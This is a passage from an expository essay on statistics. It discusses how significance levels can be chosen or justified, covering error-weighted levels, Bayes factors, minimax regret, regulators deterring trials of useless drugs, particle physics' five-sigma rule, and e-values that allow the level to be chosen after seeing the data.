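DeGroot's idea had little effect on practice for decades. Mudge and three other biologists revived it in 2012, using a computer search instead of a formula. The search tries different values of α, calculates β for each from an ordinary power analysis, and keeps the α with the lowest average error. This works for any test whose power a researcher can calculate. They recommend treating the hypotheses as equally probable and the errors as equally serious unless there are good grounds for doing otherwise.

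One example from Mudge and colleagues is a study of frog tadpoles in eight lakes that never had fish and three lakes from which conservationists had removed trout three years earlier. The tadpoles were sparser in the three lakes, but the p-value was 0.14 and the original author reported no significant difference. With so few lakes, a test at 5% would miss a difference of 1.5 standard deviations about half the time. For detecting a difference of that size, they calculated a best level of 19%, which lowers β from 0.49 to 0.21. The best level was 27% for a difference of 1 standard deviation and 32% for a difference of 0.5, so the result is significant at all three levels.

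Mudge and colleagues' method corrects a fault in the original analysis, which treated a study with little power as evidence that the lakes had recovered. But the evidence for the new verdict is also weak, because the observed difference is at most about twice as probable under any of the three alternatives as under the null hypothesis. Mudge and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for a strong conclusion and that the data only lean towards a difference, but a reader who saw only the word "significant" would not know this.

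Lakens rewrote the method for psychologists in 2019. His example uses a two-sided test to look for a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. If both errors count equally, the best level is 13% with 50 people per group, 5.1% with 100 and 0.9% with 200. With 100 per group, the best level falls to 1.9% if a false positive is four times as serious, and rises to 7.9% if the alternative is twice as probable as the null hypothesis. Lakens and Maximilian Maier developed this into *Justify Your Alpha* (2022), which lets researchers either minimise the combined error rate or balance the two rates, as Arrow had proposed. It also describes a separate method that lowers α as the sample grows, to avoid Lindley's paradox. Maier and Lakens provide free software for all these calculations in *Justifying Alpha Levels for Hypothesis Tests*.

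### Hypotheses that cover a range of values

So far the alternative has been a single value. When the effect could have any of several sizes, Pericchi and Pereira extend DeGroot's method by averaging β over those sizes, with weights that add up to 1. They do the same for Lindley's problem. If the null hypothesis also covers a range of values, they average α in the same way.

The rule for the best test is the same, except that it uses average probabilities instead of single ones. The researcher should reject the null hypothesis whenever the data's average probability under the alternative is more than ω times their average probability under the null. The ratio of the two averages, which replaces the likelihood ratio, is called the Bayes factor. Bayesian statisticians use it to measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another.

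The averaging makes the best level fall more slowly as the sample grows. In Lindley's example, where the alternative is spread evenly over an interval one standard deviation long, an ω of 3 gives a two-sided level of about 2.6% with 100 measurements, 0.7% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 10,000. In the running example, the level is already 0.02% with 100 measurements. The difference arises because Lindley's alternative includes tiny effects, and no test can reliably distinguish the tiniest from zero, even with a huge sample.

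Pericchi and Pereira also apply the Bayes factor to Freeman's trials of patients' preferences, which all have a p-value of 0.04. With 20 patients, the Bayes factor is 2.4 to 1 in favour of a real preference. With 200, it is nearly 2 to 1 in favour of the null hypothesis, rising to almost 7 to 1 with 2,000 and 220 to 1 with two million.

Grieve's 2024 article shows how much the best significance level depends on the exact hypotheses being tested. In the restless legs trial, a false positive is still three times as serious as a false negative, but the null hypothesis is now that the drug is no better than placebo, and the alternative is that it is better by any amount. The prior distribution for the drug's effect has a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of 8. The best one-sided level rises from 3.6% to 27.5%.

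The reason is that a false positive now means approving a drug whose effect is zero or worse. With losses of 3 to 1, approval has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of this is below one in four. The prior distribution is so wide that the trial's data largely determine this probability, so it is close to the one-sided p-value. With a flat prior the two would be equal, and the best level would be 25% at every sample size. Fixed-level testing can therefore be coherent when the question is only which of two treatments is better. However, a 5% level would require the researcher to consider a false positive 19 times as serious as a false negative.

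This version of the trial treats missing a benefit of a tenth of a point as no less serious than missing one of 8 points. Pericchi and Pereira deal with trivial effects by using an indifference region, a range around the null value in which the difference is too small to justify abandoning the null hypothesis. They illustrate it with an experiment on whether a supposedly gifted person could influence a machine that produced random zeros and ones. Out of 104,490,000 digits, 50.018% were of the chosen kind, with a p-value of 0.0003. As in the trial, the conclusion depends on the smallest effect that matters. If deviations of up to 0.02 percentage points are unimportant, the odds that the true deviation is unimportant are about 2 to 1. If the limit is 0.03 points, they are 169 to 1.

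### Who chooses the weights

Critics often complain that nobody can justify a particular ω. Mudge and colleagues leave the losses to each field, and suggest that the people affected might agree on a ratio even when they can't put a figure on the loss from either error. Their default of equal weights is convenient but far from neutral. In a field where nine null hypotheses in ten are true, it treats a false negative as nine times as serious as a false positive. They are right, though, that using the 5% level does not avoid the problem, since it also implies some ω.

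More worryingly, an analyst who already knows the p-value can choose the weights, or the smallest relationship of interest, to get a desired result, and can find a respectable argument for the choice. Two examples from Mudge and colleagues show how easy this would be. In a comparison of crop yields on three soils, with a p-value of 0.025, the best level is 0.7% if a false positive is four times as serious as a false negative, 1.4% if they are equally serious, and 2.8% if it is a quarter as serious. Only the last makes the result significant. In a study of gene activity and aerobic capacity in 43 men, with a p-value of 0.0012, the result is significant if the smallest relationship of interest explains half of the variation between the men, but not if it explains three quarters.

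Mudge and colleagues reply that a fixed 5% level is also open to manipulation, because researchers can collect a large sample if they want a significant result and a small one if they don't. That is true, but a large sample is expensive and readers can see its size, whereas changing ω costs nothing. Their procedure calculates the level after data collection, using the variability in the data, and requires the researcher to choose only the effect size beforehand, so readers have good reason to insist that the researcher commit to ω beforehand too.

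Reporting the likelihood ratio further reduces the scope for manipulation, because readers can compare it with their own ω. With 20 measurements in the running example, an average of 0.3 is 3.8 times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis. A reader should therefore reject the null hypothesis if their ω is below 3.8, but not if it is higher.

If readers can do this, they do not need a significance level. Grieve accepts this and argues that weighing the losses from both errors leads directly to Bayesian methods. Pericchi and Pereira demonstrate the point with a coin that lands heads nine times and tails three times. The one-sided p-value is 0.073 if the experimenter planned 12 tosses and 0.033 if the plan was to stop at the third tail. A test at 5% therefore rejects the hypothesis of a fair coin only under the second plan. With equal prior weight on every bias towards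 heads, the Bayes factor is 2.7 in favour of a biased coin under either plan. The researcher rejects the hypothesis if ω is below 2.7 and does not need to know α.

Some critics will see this as a reason to reject the method, because they want a limit on how often researchers announce false discoveries. The method does limit α. Each outcome on the rejection list is more than ω times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis, so α cannot exceed the power divided by ω. But when ω is 1 or less, this limit allows almost any α. A regulator or journal that has promised the public a particular false positive rate cannot keep that promise by letting each researcher minimise expected loss. For an individual decision maker, such a promise has no obvious value, and α is mainly useful for planning, as a forecast of how often the chosen rule will reject a true null hypothesis.

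### Minimax regret for people without priors

Manski and Tetenov (2015) write in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules* that Bayesian planning is attractive when the prior is credible, but that Bayesians have struggled to advise people on how to choose a prior. Manski and Tetenov use an approach that requires no prior and weighs each error by its size.

Suppose someone must either adopt a new treatment or keep the old one. The regret of a decision rule is the average benefit lost compared with always choosing the better treatment. Tetenov (2017) explains in *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments* that regret equals the probability of choosing wrongly multiplied by the true difference between the treatments. Regret is small when the difference is very small, because a mistake hardly matters, and when it is very large, because the trial will almost certainly reveal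 it. Regret is greatest somewhere in between. The minimax regret rule makes this maximum as small as possible.

Regret matters here because minimising the worst outcome is useless as a criterion. A new treatment could be terrible and any trial might mislead, so the decision maker would never adopt one. Minimax regret also counts the benefits lost by refusing a good treatment. With normal data, the minimax-regret rule is to adopt whichever treatment did better in the trial, which is a one-sided test at a level of 50%.

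| One-sided level | Greatest regret from adopting a worse treatment | Greatest regret from keeping a worse treatment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.0082 | 0.84 | 102 |
| 2.5% | 0.0037 | 1.03 | 280 |

The regrets are measured in standard errors of the estimated difference. With a 50% level, the worst case is a true difference of about 0.75 standard errors in either direction, where the trial points to the wrong treatment 23% of the time. With a 5% level, the worst case is an improvement of about 1.5 standard errors, which the test misses more than half the time.

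Tetenov's *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria* lets the decision maker give extra weight to the regret from adopting a worse treatment. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, gives 102 as the weight that would justify a one-sided 5% test. This is the ratio in the table, since the best rule makes the two weighted regrets equal. If the size of a mistake didn't matter, a weight of 19 would be enough. The weight of 102 is so much higher because the harmful treatments that pass a 5% test are mostly only slightly harmful, while the good treatments it rejects can be much better than the old ones.

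Few people would say that a harm matters 102 times as much as an equal benefit. A 5% test can still be reasonable if the decision maker also believes that most new treatments fail. That belief is a prior probability, and anyone who relies on it should state it. The difference between the treatments also has to include side effects and the cost of switching, or the 50% rule will lead to adopting too many new treatments.

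Manski and Tetenov also use regret to choose sample sizes. The planner sets the largest tolerable average loss and recruits enough patients to keep the greatest regret below it. For a given sample size, the greatest regret is about five times as large with a 5% test as with the 50% rule. Because the greatest regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the 5% test needs about 25 times as many patients to meet the same limit. In the restless legs trial, keeping the greatest regret below half a point would take 15 patients per group if doctors used whichever treatment did better, and about 540 if they used the drug only after a significant result at 2.5%.

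The 50% rule switches everyone to a new treatment on the slightest advantage, which many people will find reckless. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) attributes the problem to averaging, since a rule can have a low average regret even though its results vary greatly from sample to sample. It proposes squaring the regret before averaging it, so that large losses count for more. The best rule then gives the new treatment to a fraction of people that grows with the strength of the evidence, rather than switching everyone at a single cut-off.

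## When one fixed level for everyone can be justified

Someone who acts alone on a test result can choose the level that suits their own losses and beliefs. A drug company, however, has to persuade a regulator, and it would usually profit from approval even if the drug did nothing. If the company could choose the error weight ω, it would have an incentive to pick one that favoured approval. Setting one level for everyone removes that choice, and it can also affect which drugs companies choose to test.

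An older reason for limiting false positives before false negatives comes from Neyman's 1957 address to Indian agricultural statisticians, *The Use of the Concept of Power in Agricultural Experimentation*. He defined the null hypothesis as the one whose false rejection is more important to avoid, and called this greater importance "postulated". The postulate holds only if the researcher has compared the two errors and chosen the null hypothesis accordingly. In one of Neyman's examples, the null hypothesis is that a treatment succeeds no more than half the time. A false positive then means adopting a useless or harmful treatment, so the postulate is reasonable.

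The case for one fixed level fails when researchers pick the null hypothesis for convenience. Neyman described farm trials in which researchers tested whether one treatment changed the effect of another. If this interaction was not significant, they ignored it and reported each treatment's average effect. The null hypothesis was no interaction, but missing a real one could lead to serious mistakes about both treatments. Neyman often found that such trials had only about an even chance of detecting an interaction large enough to matter. He thought researchers could act on the null hypothesis only if that chance was high, say 95% or more.

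Where false positives are worse than false negatives, that justifies an ω above 1, but not any particular significance level. Neyman left the level "totally at the disposal of the experimenter", who should choose it and the sample size after looking at a table of the test's power. The chance of detecting a treatment that succeeds 70% of the time is only 30% with 15 repetitions and a level of about 1%, but 81% with 40 repetitions and a level of about 5%.

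### Making useless products unprofitable to test

A stronger case for limiting α comes from economics. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, considers a company that knows whether its product works and a regulator that doesn't. The regulator announces a significance level, and the company then decides whether to pay for a trial. Let c be the cost of the trial and b the company's profit from approval, before subtracting that cost. A useless product wins approval with probability α, so the expected gain from testing it is

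αb − c.

This is negative whenever α is below c/b, so a company that cares only about expected profit will not test a product it knows to be useless.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give an example of a $10 million trial with a 5% significance level and 80% power.

| Profit from approval | Expected gain from testing a useless drug at 5% | Level at which the gain is zero |
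|---|---|---|
| $100 million | −$5 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | +$40 million | 1% |

In the first case, only companies with effective drugs run trials, so every approved drug works. In the second, companies with useless drugs also run trials. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs are useless. Lowering the significance level to 0.5% turns a company's expected gain of $40 million from testing a useless drug into an expected loss of $5 million, so companies stop testing useless drugs.

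The limit c/b does not depend on the power of the test, because a useless drug's chance of approval is α however good the trial is at detecting effective ones. Power matters to a company with an effective drug, which expects to gain (1 − β)b − c. Any sensible test has power above α, so this company still expects a profit when α = c/b.

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, notes that ordinary decision theory has trouble explaining why researchers first limit α and then make β as small as possible. Companies' ability to choose whether to run trials gives a reason for this order. When they have that choice, a regulator who wants to avoid the worst outcome no longer has to reject everything, because a level of c/b keeps the bad products out and makes the worst outcome zero. A lower level rejects more good products without giving any further protection,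 and a higher level makes it profitable to test some products that are slightly worse than the existing ones.

The argument also answers the objection that fixed-level testing is dominated. That objection relied on raising α in one study and lowering it in another to reduce both average error rates. If both studies are already at the limit c/b, raising α in either one attracts useless products, and lowering it in the other prevents no false positives, because nobody is testing useless products there.

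Lowering the level from 5% to 1% without enlarging the trial still reduces power, from 80% to 56% in the $1 billion example. If there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, the regulator avoids one useless approval for every 0.24 effective drugs it loses, which is worthwhile unless useless drugs do very little harm. If useless and effective drugs are equally common, the stricter level is worthwhile only if approving a useless drug is at least 4.7 times as bad as missing an effective one.

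Tetenov found that a regulator with a prior distribution over possible products should always choose a level somewhat above c/b, because the extra bad products are only slightly bad, while every good product has a better chance of approval. As the share of bad products approaches 100%, the best level approaches c/b. Regulators may have difficulty estimating this share because nobody sees the proposals that are deterred. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), the regulator looks for the p-value threshold that minimises a combination of false positives and false negatives, knowing that companies will decide whether to take part.

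### One limit or many

Deterrence justifies fixing the level in advance, but the limit c/b differs between products. Tetenov estimated it for Phase III trials, the final trials of new drugs, on which companies spent an average of $119.2 million. Tetenov had no direct figure for profits, so he used the average research cost of an approved drug, $802 million, because an earlier analysis had found the two to be about equal. The resulting limit is 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn 5.5 times as much as the average drug, which lowers their limit to 2.7%.

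That is close to the 2.5% one-sided level customary in drug trials. A regulator who can't predict which drugs will sell best, and who wants to deter useless candidates even in the most lucrative markets, could therefore defend a level of about 2.5% for everyone. Makers of ordinary drugs would then face a much stricter test than deterrence requires.

Bates and colleagues were less reassured about profitable drugs. A company knowingly seeking approval for a placebo would run small, cheap trials, so they assumed a total cost of $50 million. They examined three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval rules. The last column of the table is the cost divided by the chance of approval.

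| Rule | Chance that a placebo wins approval | Profit above which testing a placebo pays |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial, at a two-sided level of 1% | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Two trials, at least one significant | 4.94% | $1 billion |

The first rule deters bluffing for all but a few of the best-selling drugs in history. The third rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

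These figures have become more relevant because the FDA now requires one pivotal trial by default instead of two (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). If a single trial at a one-sided level of 2.5% were enough, a placebo would be 40 times as likely to win approval as under the two-trial rule. Testing a placebo would then be profitable if the approved drug were worth more than $2 billion, assuming one trial costs as much as the two did together, or more than $1 billion if it costs half as much. The FDA also requires confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug works or results from related drugs, so how well the rule deters companies from testing ineffective drugs now depends heavily on how demanding that requirement is.

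Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out other deterrents, including lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a drug with weak evidence. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) also states its assumption that profit depends on the regulator's decision and not on whether the drug works. If doctors soon notice that a drug is useless, b is smaller and the limit is higher.

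They also propose a way to set the right limit for each drug without knowing its profits. The regulator lets the company choose how its permitted profit will depend on the trial's result, provided the average permitted profit for a useless drug does not exceed the cost of the trial. Dividing the permitted profit by the cost gives an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true.

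Suppose the company can earn at most b. It gains nothing from permission to earn more, so its best plan is to ask for the full b after some results and nothing after the others. The condition on useless drugs then limits the probability of the results that lead it to ask for b to c/b under the null hypothesis. To maximize its profit within this limit, the company chooses the likelihood-ratio test at level c/b, which gives it the best chance of approval if its drug works. The regulator doesn't need to know b. However, the FDA would have to cap profits, which it doesn't do now. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends this framework to adaptive trials, with the regulator deciding how widely a company may market its treatment.

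Cost also determines whether a company that tests many hypotheses should face a stricter level for each. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, conclude that the level should be stricter to the extent that research costs stay the same as hypotheses are added. If one trial costs c and gives a useless drug ten chances to earn b, the expected gain is 10αb − c, so the limit on α falls to a tenth of c/b. This is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. If ten tests cost ten times as much, the limit stays at c/b and no correction is needed. For the same reason, if each trial of a useless drug loses money on average, a company can't expect to profit by repeating trials until one succeeds.

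A larger trial costs more, which raises c/b, so the level that deters bluffing rises with the sample size, whereas the level that minimises expected loss usually falls. In 2014 Tetenov gave an extreme example in which companies know their product's quality exactly and can spend as much on a trial as a useless product would earn. The regulator could then approve every product whose maker spent that much, whatever the data showed, because only makers of good products would find it worthwhile. A deterrent level therefore shows what a company was willing to risk on its product, and readers need the likelihood ratio to judge how strongly the data support it.

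### Companies that are unsure of their own products

Few companies know that a candidate drug is useless. More often they think it is unlikely to work, and a level of c/b does not deter them from testing such a drug. In the $1 billion example, with a level of 1% and a power of 56%, a company that gives its drug a 1% chance of working has about a 1.6% chance of approval, so it expects to gain $5.5 million by running the trial. If many companies tested similar drugs, almost two thirds of those approved would be useless.

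A stricter level can limit this share. A company runs a trial only if it puts the chance of approval at c/b or more. The chance that its drug is useless and wins approval anyway is at most α. If companies judge their chances correctly, the share of useless drugs among those approved is therefore at most

α ÷ (c/b).

To keep this share below 10%, the regulator has to set α at a tenth of c/b, or 0.1% in this example. Power would then fall to 27% in a trial of the same size. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) proves a more general upper bound of this kind, which accounts for companies' attitudes to risk.

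Tetenov's results for companies unsure of their product's quality are more favourable to c/b, partly because a product at the boundary of his null hypothesis does no net harm if approved. He showed that, with normal data, companies will not run trials that leave the regulator worse off on average, provided that each further improvement in a product adds no more to profit than the one before. In his counterexample, which breaks this condition, a product earns nothing if harmful, 1 if neutral and 10 if excellent. The trial costs 0.5, so c/b sets the level at 50%. A company that thinks its product has a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being excellent expects to gain 0.34, while the regulator expects to lose. Drug profits may well follow this pattern, since a few very successful drugs earn far more than the rest.

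### Levels that minimise harm to patients

A different approach to drug approval starts with what each error does to patients. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, choose the level and sample size that minimise the expected harm. As Grieve sets out their model, the harm is proportional to

c₁Nα + c₂Nβ + c₁n + c₂γNn,

where N is the number of patients who might take the drug and n is the number in each arm of the trial. The harm to each patient is c₁ from taking a useless drug and c₂ from going without an effective one. The first two terms are the expected harm from wrong decisions after the trial. The third is the harm to trial participants who receive a useless drug, and the fourth is the harm from delaying an effective drug while the trial recruits more people, with γ setting how much each extra participant adds. For a given sample size,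 only the first two terms depend on the level, and the problem becomes the familiar one of minimising ωα + β, with ω equal to c₁/c₂.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version of the analysis, report these best one-sided levels, compared with the standard 2.5%:

| Disease | Best level |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
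| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% |

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2017) later gave significance levels of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. Only about 1% of patients with the most advanced pancreatic cancer survive for five years, so regulators would harm them far less by approving a drug that doesn't work than by rejecting one that does.

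The harm figures come from a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States. The null hypothesis is that the drug is ineffective and has side effects, which is deliberately pessimistic. The analysis also assumes that half of the drugs entering trials are effective. Bates and colleagues object that the analysis ignores how companies would respond to looser standards. At a significance level of 27.9%, a company can expect to profit from testing an ineffective drug whenever approval is worth more than 3.6 times the cost of the trial.

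This objection affects the recommended level through the prior probabilities. Bates and colleagues use a case from Isakov and colleagues in which missing an effective drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one. For a trial with a signal size of 2.83, as in the restless legs example, the best level depends on how many useless drugs enter.

| Useless drugs per effective drug | Error weight (ω) | Best one-sided level |
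|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 10 | 1 | 7.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3% |

If a level of 27% attracted ten useless drugs for every effective one, it would no longer be the best level for the drugs in the trials. A regulator therefore has to estimate the mix of drugs that each level would attract. Data on today's trials can't provide that estimate, because companies chose which drugs to test under today's standards. For a disease as deadly as pancreatic cancer, though, even a mix of ten to one would justify a level three times the usual 2.5%. The regulator can also deter bluffing without a strict level, by making trials more expensive for companies or approval less profitable. Tetenov points out that the US Orphan Drug Act does the reverse for rare diseases, aiming to reduce trial costs and increase profits so that companies will develop drugs at all.

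Regulators already have room to vary the level. In ICH E9, the international guideline on statistics in drug trials, which the FDA publishes for American use, the conventional error rates are 5% or less for false positives and 10% to 20% for false negatives. The guideline allows the false positive rate to depend on the prior plausibility of the hypothesis and the desired impact of the results, and adds that other values for either rate "may be acceptable or even preferable in some cases". But according to Montazerhodjat and Lo, the published descriptions of the FDA's programmes to speed up drugs for serious conditions mention no change in the statistical threshold.

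The guideline also notes that a low false negative rate is in the company's own interest. This is a practical argument for a common level, because the regulator can fix α and let the company, which knows more about the drug and pays for the trial, decide how much power the trial should have.

### A common threshold for science

A similar argument about journals arose in 2018, when Daniel Benjamin and colleagues proposed lowering the usual significance level from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new findings. Lakens and colleagues replied that researchers should choose and justify a level for each study. Grieve, who summarises the exchange, sides with Lakens because a blanket level ignores context and is essentially arbitrary.

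The stricter level has a clear benefit where most null hypotheses are true. If nine in ten are true and power is 80%, it cuts the share of significant results that are false positives from 36% to 5%. But keeping power at 80% takes about 70% more participants, and without them power drops to 50%. Where only half of the null hypotheses are true, the share of false positives is already low at the old level, and the extra participants would probably be more useful in other studies. The proposal therefore suits some fields much better than others, and it still has the defect of using the same level at every sample size.

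The incentive argument gives it some further support. Suppose a researcher can run an online survey in a week and values a publication as much as 40 weeks of work. If the researcher tests worthless ideas at a 5% level, each week of work produces, on average, publications worth two weeks of work to them. At 0.5%, it produces only a fifth of a week's worth, which is less than the work it took. But a field experiment that takes two years needs no such deterrent, and a common level of 0.5% makes it harder to publish. Michaillat and McCloskey, in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, also start from the greater rewards that significant results bring researchers, and adjust the cut-offs for the efforts researchers make to obtain such results.

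Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, argues that journals should drop the threshold. Journals that require significance still reject many significant results, so they must already have other criteria, and Gelman recommends relying on those. For practical decisions, he recommends weighing costs and benefits while accounting for uncertainty in the data. Dropping the threshold would remove the reward for crossing it, but researchers would still be rewarded for publishing, so editors would still need some way to discourage cheap studies of unpromising ideas. Requiring larger samples would do this directly by making studies more expensive.

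### Five standard deviations in particle physics

Particle physics uses a threshold of five standard deviations, which is far stricter than anything either side proposed for the rest of science. Malinsky describes it as an unwritten convention of the journals, which use the word "observation" only for results that pass the threshold and accept weaker results under a more modest label, such as "evidence for" a particle.

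That second label makes the strict level less harmful than it looks. A physicist with a result at three standard deviations can still publish it, and the experiment usually goes on collecting data. A signal expected to reach three standard deviations after one year should reach five after 2.8 years at the same rate, so a false negative often only delays a discovery. Physicists can also search one expensive data set for many possible particles. This is the situation in which costs stay fixed as the number of hypotheses grows, and a level of 3 in 10 million would keep the overall chance of a false claim below 5% across about 170,000 searches.

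None of this answers Malinsky's complaint, because it doesn't explain why the level should be the same for every amount of data. For an experiment with a signal size of 5, the rule has a power of 50% and is best only if ω is about 270,000. With four times the data, the signal size is 10 and the same rule is best only if ω is 1.

How much physicists lose by using one fixed level depends on which experiments they compare. Suppose one search has a signal size of 5 and another, with nine times the data, has a signal size of 15. Moving almost all of the second search's α to the first would raise the first search's power from 50% to about 55% without changing the average false positive rate. The second search would still almost never miss a real particle. This improvement is modest, and physicists may reasonably prefer a rule that nobody can adjust to suit a favourite result. They also avoid much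 of the harm a fixed level can do in large samples because, as Malinsky notes, they report the highest level of significance their data reach, not just that the result passed five sigma.

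## Choosing or changing the level after seeing the data

Researchers outside physics also report the strictest level their data reach. A researcher who planned a test at 5% and finds a p-value of 0.008 will often call the result "significant at 1%". The p-value is below 0.01, but the phrase misstates the test's error rate, which is still the planned 5%.

Suppose the researcher in the running example has 20 measurements with an average of 0.62, which gives that p-value. If the average had been 0.3, with a p-value of 0.026, the same researcher would have reported significance at 5%. The researcher is in fact rejecting whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less, and this rule rejects 5% of true null hypotheses whatever level the researcher reports.

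Koning (2023) works through this rule in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*. Of 10,000 studies with a true null hypothesis, 100 have p-values of 0.01 or less and 400 have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Only rejections carry the 1% label, so all 100 studies that carry it are false positives.

Choosing the level after seeing the p-value can raise a company's expected loss above its limit, even though false claims "at 1%" still turn up in only 1% of studies. Suppose the company will accept an expected loss of £1,000 if the null hypothesis is true. It can then take an action that would lose £20,000 if a 5% test rejects the null, or one that would lose £100,000 if a 1% test does. If it instead waits for the p-value, taking the larger action when p is at most 0.01 and the smaller one when p is between 0.01 and 0.05, its expected loss is 0.04 × £20,000 + 0.01 × £100,000, or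 £1,800.

The same factor of 1.8 is the expected value of a ratio that equals 1/α for a false rejection at level α and 0 otherwise. If the level is fixed in advance, the expected ratio is at most 1. In *Choosing alpha post hoc*, Hemerik and Koning (2024) get 1.9 for a researcher who picks between 0.005 and 0.05 after seeing the data, and they worry that the campaign for a 0.005 threshold will leave some fields using both thresholds. Each further threshold ten times as strict adds another 0.9, so the expected ratio is infinite for someone who always "rejects at level p". Hemerik and Koning suggest registering α before the study, using e-values or turning to Bayesian analysis.

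### Why people want to choose late

Registration works if the decision is known in advance, but often it isn't. Grünwald (2024), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, imagines a vaccine trial planned to decide whether to vaccinate everyone over 60. The result is much stronger than expected and the virus is spreading faster, so officials now consider vaccinating everyone over 40, which would mean a larger loss if the vaccine did not work. In another of Grünwald's examples, a company finds a 15-year-old report on a medicine that was then too expensive to make. The researchers tested at 5% and found p-values below 0.01. Production is now cheap, and the company would make the medicine if a test at 1% had rejected the null hypothesis, but the researchers had set the level at 5%.

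The data can also change how harmful an error would be. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) discusses a trial of two treatments in which only the second has more adverse events than the control. Wrongly adopting that treatment would now do more harm, a good reason to demand stronger evidence for it.

It would be too strict to require that the chance of a false rejection, given the reported level, be no higher than that level. Koning shows that this would rule out even overly cautious reporting. A researcher who tests at 1% but reports each rejection as "significant at 2%" breaks the requirement. The 2% label appears only on rejections, so if the null hypothesis is true, the chance of a false rejection given that label is 100%.

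### A guarantee that allows a late choice

Grünwald's solution uses e-values, which Bates and colleagues used for drug approval. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The researcher chooses how to calculate the e-value before seeing the data, and rejects the null hypothesis at level α if the e-value is at least 1/α, which is 20 for a level of 5% and 100 for 1%.

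The proof that α can wait takes a few lines. Let R be 1 if the researcher rejects and 0 otherwise, and let e be the e-value. Then, whatever the data,

R/α ≤ e.

If the researcher rejects, e is at least 1/α, which is R/α. If not, R/α is 0, and e cannot be lower. Taking expected values under the null hypothesis gives

expected value of R/α ≤ expected value of e ≤ 1.

This argument does not require α to be constant. When α is constant, the result reduces to the ordinary guarantee that the false positive rate is at most α.

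Koning proved the converse, that every test with this property is equivalent to an e-value test. The most damaging level a researcher could pick is the p-value, the smallest level at which the test rejects. R/α then equals 1/p, so the guarantee holds for every choice of level only if the expected value of 1/p is at most 1, which makes 1/p an e-value. Ordinary p-values don't meet this condition because the expected value of 1/p is infinite.

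For two simple hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is an e-value because its expected value under the null hypothesis is 1. Multiplying each outcome's likelihood ratio by its probability under the null gives its probability under the alternative, and these probabilities add up to 1. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain e-values as a gambler's winnings. The gambler bets £1 against the null hypothesis at odds that give no expected profit if it is true, so turning £1 into £20 casts doubt on it. A small e-value need not support the null hypothesis, because the gambler may have bet badly or hardly at all.

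In the running example, the average of 0.62 has a likelihood ratio of about 15. A researcher who uses this ratio as the e-value can reject at the 6.5% level, but not at 5% or 1%.

### What the freedom costs

| Measurements | β of the ordinary 5% test | β when rejection needs a likelihood ratio of 20 | False positive rate with a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.091 | 0.31 | 0.006 |
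| 100 | 0.00000026 | 0.002 | 0.00008 |

With 20 measurements, the ordinary 5% test rejects once the likelihood ratio reaches 1.58. Requiring a ratio of 20 lowers the true level from 5% to 0.6% but more than triples β. At that threshold, the researcher would need 39 measurements to bring β back to 0.091.

This test is coherent, unlike fixed-level testing, because its likelihood-ratio cut-off is the same at every sample size. But a cut-off of 20 is best only for someone whose error weight ω is 20, and few people who write "5%" have decided that false positives deserve that much weight.

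Grünwald notes that researchers can often recover the lost power by analysing the data as they arrive. If they stop as soon as the likelihood ratio reaches 20, they have at most a 5% chance of ever stopping when the null hypothesis is true. When the alternative is true, they would stop after about 15 measurements on average, but some studies would run much longer. Researchers would also need a separate rule for when to give up.

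An e-value can also allow less freedom to choose the level after seeing the data. *Bentkus-type asymptotic e-values* (2026) describes the extreme case, an all-or-nothing e-value. If it equals 20 when the p-value is 0.05 or less, and 0 otherwise, it reproduces the ordinary 5% test with its full power, but it can never reject at 4.9%, however strong the data.

Between these extremes, *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) treats an e-value as a test with several possible levels. A researcher who expects to need either 5% or 1% could set the e-value to 100 for p-values up to 0.005, 20 for those above 0.005 and up to 0.03, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value under the null hypothesis is 100 × 0.005 + 20 × 0.025 = 1. With 20 measurements, β is 0.14 at the 5% level and 0.34 at the 1% level, compared with 0.091 and 0.26 for ordinary tests with levels fixed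 in advance. The p-value of 0.008 would lead to rejection at 5% but not at 1%. For anyone who can list the likely decisions beforehand, this is a much better trade-off than the likelihood ratio.

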